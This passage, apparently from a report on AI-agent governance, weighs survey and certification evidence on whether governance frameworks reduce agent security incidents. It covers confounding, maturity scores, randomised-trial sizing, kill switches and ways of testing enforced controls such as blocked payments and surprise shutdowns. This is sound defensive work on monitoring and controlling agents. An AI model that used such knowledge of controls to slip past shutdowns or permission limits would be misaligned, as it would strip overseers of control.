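In the same survey, Teleport reports an incident rate of 72% for organisations that were confident in their AI deployments and 33% for the rest. *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* describes a similar result from FusionAuth, which sells login and identity software. The organisations that felt most prepared reported being hit hardest.

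Teleport calls overconfidence a security liability, and it may be one. Confident companies may also run more agents, or have monitoring that finds incidents other companies miss. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the surveys cannot separate them.

Company size can produce the same pattern. In this invented example, a framework halves the risk of an incident in both large and small companies. Large companies are more likely to have a framework, and they have more incidents because they run more agents.

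| | With a framework | Without a framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Large companies** | 80 incidents in 800 companies (10%) | 40 in 200 (20%) |
| **Small companies** | 4 in 200 (2%) | 32 in 800 (4%) |
| **All companies** | 84 in 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 in 1,000 (7.2%) |

Anyone who saw only the bottom row would think the framework made things worse. A framework can also look more effective than it is. A company with a large security budget can afford both a framework and a team that would have prevented most incidents without it. Caution has a similar effect, because companies that give their agents only simple work may have few incidents for that reason. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports on a survey of 500 enterprises by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research, in which almost 60% said their most advanced agents performed simple,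 rules-based tasks.

Definitions of an incident also differ between surveys. Economist Enterprise produced the study at the top of the range with support from the data security company Rubrik, and the news agency AAP carried it.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economist Enterprise and Rubrik** | More than 800 decision-makers whose companies run agents | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |
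| **Gravitee** | 919 executives and practitioners | An agent security incident in the past 12 months | 88% |
| **FusionAuth** | Organisations in its 2026 survey | A confirmed AI identity-related incident in the past 12 months | 65% |
| **Teleport** | 205 security and infrastructure leaders | A confirmed or suspected AI-related incident | 59% |
| **IBM** | 602 organisations that had a data breach | A security incident involving an AI model or application | 21% |

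A definition of an incident that covers 98% of companies is useless for judging frameworks, because there are almost no companies without an incident to compare against. A company that sent one email to the wrong person would count the same as one that lost its customer database. Useful research would need to count only incidents above a set level of harm, such as a loss of more than $10,000 or any leak of personal data.

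### What older certification schemes suggest

Researchers have had longer to study certification in computer security and workplace safety. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies that an organisation has five basic technical protections: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, access control and protection against malware. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims.

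Insurance claims are a better measure than survey answers, because a company has to show a loss to be paid. But organisations choose whether to seek Cyber Essentials certification, and careful ones may be more likely to do so, so the headline figure does not separate the effect of the controls from the effect of being a careful organisation. The figure is still encouraging for the technical part of agent governance, because the scheme checks for particular protections rather than for a good process.

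ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security, is a closer match to the management side because, like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it certifies a management system. Studies of it have often measured business results instead of breaches. *Information security and value creation* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2022) found that US-listed companies became more profitable and productive after certification. Certification could have this effect by reassuring customers, even if it didn't prevent any attacks.

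*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Using more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology worked better in hospitals that the researchers classed as "substantive" adopters, which had built security into their work, than in "symbolic" ones, which had adopted it mainly for appearances. The researchers inferred these classes from features such as size, age and ownership, without directly observing how each hospital used its technology.

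The strongest evidence for a management standard comes from workplace safety. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a safety standard later replaced by ISO 45001. They used injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to compare certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries. After certification, their injuries and illnesses fell by about 20% relative to the comparison group.

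That result shows that a management system can do more than produce documents, and it separates the two effects that the Cyber Essentials figure combines. But the conditions for agents are different. American employers have to record injuries under common rules, while companies have no shared definition of an agent incident. Factory hazards also change slowly, whereas an agent's vendor can replace its model overnight and an attacker can study its defences, so a check on an agent may be out of date within a month. Nobody has measured the effect of management systems on agent incidents, though a 20% reduction is a reasonable guess for what a good one might achieve.

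### Do maturity scores predict anything?

A company could have a framework and apply it badly, so a fair study would have to measure the quality of governance. Several maturity models include scores for this, but researchers have not tested whether companies with higher scores on the main ones have fewer incidents.

The CASE framework gives a company a score from 0 to 1 on each of four layers: control of individual agents, interactions among agents, human supervision, and day-to-day operations. It then combines them:

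score = 0.6 × the lowest layer + 0.4 × the average of all four

A company with scores of 0.75, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 averages 0.56, but its combined score is only 0.375 because its second layer is weak. Raising the second layer to 0.50 would lift the combined score to 0.55, while raising the first layer by the same amount would lift it only to 0.40. Under CASE, the company should therefore spend its money on the weakest layer.

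That advice may be sound, since an attacker can look for the weakest point. But Telukunta and colleagues derived the formula from a theory of how failures spread and did not use incident data to choose the weight of 0.6. If most harm came from poorly controlled single agents, a company that followed the score could spend its money in the wrong place.

The researchers tested parts of their theory on public evidence. They coded 62 incidents and found that 82% involved failures on more than one layer. They also scored 35 companies' deployments using case studies, engineering blogs and job advertisements. All 35 fell in the lowest of five bands, and 28 had the same four scores. None showed any control over interactions among agents.

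Those scores are probably too low, because the researchers treated anything a company had not published as absent, and few companies describe their security controls in blog posts. Since 28 of the 35 deployments have identical scores, the scores cannot explain any differences in incident rates among those 28. The study also did not collect incident rates for the 35 deployments. Telukunta and colleagues report that two of their predictions failed, and they call for independent tests across many organisations.

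*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a more detailed evaluation of individual agents. It covers 12 areas, including authority, memory, tool safety and behaviour after a failure, and rates each from 0 (uncontrolled) to 4 (enforced, monitored, recorded and replayable). An agent that does high-risk work should reach at least level 3, meaning that software enforces the control while the agent runs.

In one hypothetical example, a finance agent receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000. Payments above $50,000 need a second approval, which is missing. With the CAGE-1 controls, the system holds the payment, records why, and lets an evaluator replay the request after someone has approved it. The agent's scores for tool safety and failure behaviour both rise from 1 to 4, but these scores are illustrative and don't come from a real agent.

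Sure suggests validating CAGE-1 on three to five agents by introducing faults such as outdated documents and missing approvals. That would show whether the evaluation raises the right questions and gives managers useful evidence. Five agents would be far too few to show whether agents with high scores cause less harm.

Telukunta and colleagues report simulation results for another maturity model that link higher maturity to fewer risk incidents. A simulation can help a company think through how controls might interact, but it cannot confirm that they work in a real company, because whoever builds it has to decide how much each control reduces risk.

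Comparing scores with incidents also requires different assessors to arrive at similar scores. Naik, Poudel and colleagues (*AgentStripes*, 2026) tested this for their own scoring model, which grades one released version of an agent from 0 to 7. They applied it to 30 public agent projects, with language models as judges. When the judges saw the same evidence twice, 27 of the 30 projects got the same result. When the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 did. Two companies with equally good governance could therefore get different scores because one had kept better records. The researchers say they have not yet validated their levels.

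### What a real test would take

The most convincing test would be a randomised trial. Researchers would recruit companies that use agents, randomly assign half to adopt a framework immediately, and ask the rest to wait. Random assignment would make the groups similar in size, budget and caution. After a year, the researchers would compare incidents in the two groups.

Serious incidents are uncommon, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose 5% of companies without a framework have a serious incident in a year, and the framework cuts that to 2.5%. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm if the framework does nothing. The number of companies needed in each group is

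(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975) ÷ (0.05 − 0.025)² ≈ 900

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% requirements. With 900 companies in each group, the researchers would expect about 45 incidents without the framework and 22 or 23 with it. The size of the trial depends heavily on how common incidents are and how much the framework helps:

| Yearly incident rate without the framework | Rate with it | Companies needed in each group |
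|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 10% | About 200 |
| **5%** | 2.5% | About 900 |
| **5%** | 4% | About 6,700 |
| **1%** | 0.5% | About 4,700 |

The third row assumes a 20% reduction, like the one in workplace safety. A real effect of that size could be well worth having, yet go undetected in any study a university could afford. But if least privilege really cut the incident rate from 76% to 17%, as Teleport's figures might suggest, a trial with about a dozen companies in each group would probably detect it.

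Even a large trial could miss a real benefit if the framework also improves detection. Suppose the framework halves the incident rate from 5% to 2.5%, and companies with it detect every incident while companies without it detect only half. Both groups would report a rate of 2.5%, and the framework would appear useless. The researchers would need a measure that does not depend on each company's own monitoring, such as insurance claims, or they would need an outside team to search every company's records in the same way.

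Companies in the waiting group may also adopt the framework early, particularly after a publicised attack, and those in the other group may adopt only part of it. Both would shrink the difference between the groups. An insurer or a large agent platform could run such a trial more easily than a university because it already has thousands of customers. A platform could switch on strict permissions by default for a random half of its new customers, then compare the two halves' later losses. This would test one control instead of a whole framework, but no company would have to rewrite its policies.

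### Are frameworks mostly paperwork?

Sceptics say that frameworks produce documents and committees without changing what agents do. IBM's study partly supports them. The share of breached organisations with no AI policy fell from 41% to 35%, according to Emerging Europe, but the share with a finished policy also fell, from 37% to 32%. The share with policies "still in development", which do not yet restrict any agent, rose from 22% to 33%.

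Slow procedures can also do harm. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes the cloud company AWS's interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still used reviews designed for six-month IT projects to approve work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and AWS concludes that the policy then pushes such work "underground". AWS has an interest in faster approval because it sells services that companies use to build agents, but the incentive to bypass slow reviews is real.

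A control that exists on paper can also fail in practice because no one has tested it. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, the consultant Sumeet Chabria says, "A kill switch you haven't tested in production isn't a control."

Defenders of frameworks can answer that the criticism applies much less to limits that software enforces. Sure similarly distinguishes evidence of compliance from control. After the money has gone, a log may show that the finance agent paid $75,000 without approval, and an auditor may be satisfied that the log is complete. A control has to stop the payment before it takes effect.

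A company can test directly whether its controls block forbidden actions, without a trial of 1,800 companies. The manufacturer from the earlier examples could send its payment system several hundred forbidden requests, such as payments to unknown accounts, and count how many get through. Once the agent is in use, the company can also count the requests that the system blocks. If it blocks 12 payments to unknown accounts in a year, and staff find that four would have gone to fraudsters, the company can tell without a comparison group that the limit prevented four losses. The earlier experiments on gateways, permissions and model defences were tests of this kind, though most used benchmarks rather than working companies.

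A company can also test some of the organisational parts of a framework. It can start a harmless unregistered agent on its own network and time how long staff take to find it, or order a surprise shutdown and count how many actions the agent completes before it stops. The effects of a board's statement of acceptable risk or an annual click-through training course are harder to measure. The sceptics' case is strongest for these parts, and a company has most reason to ask what would change if it dropped them.

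Companies with technical limits still need the paperwork. The manufacturer's gateway could pass every test, and an agent missing from the inventory could still bypass it and pay any recipient.
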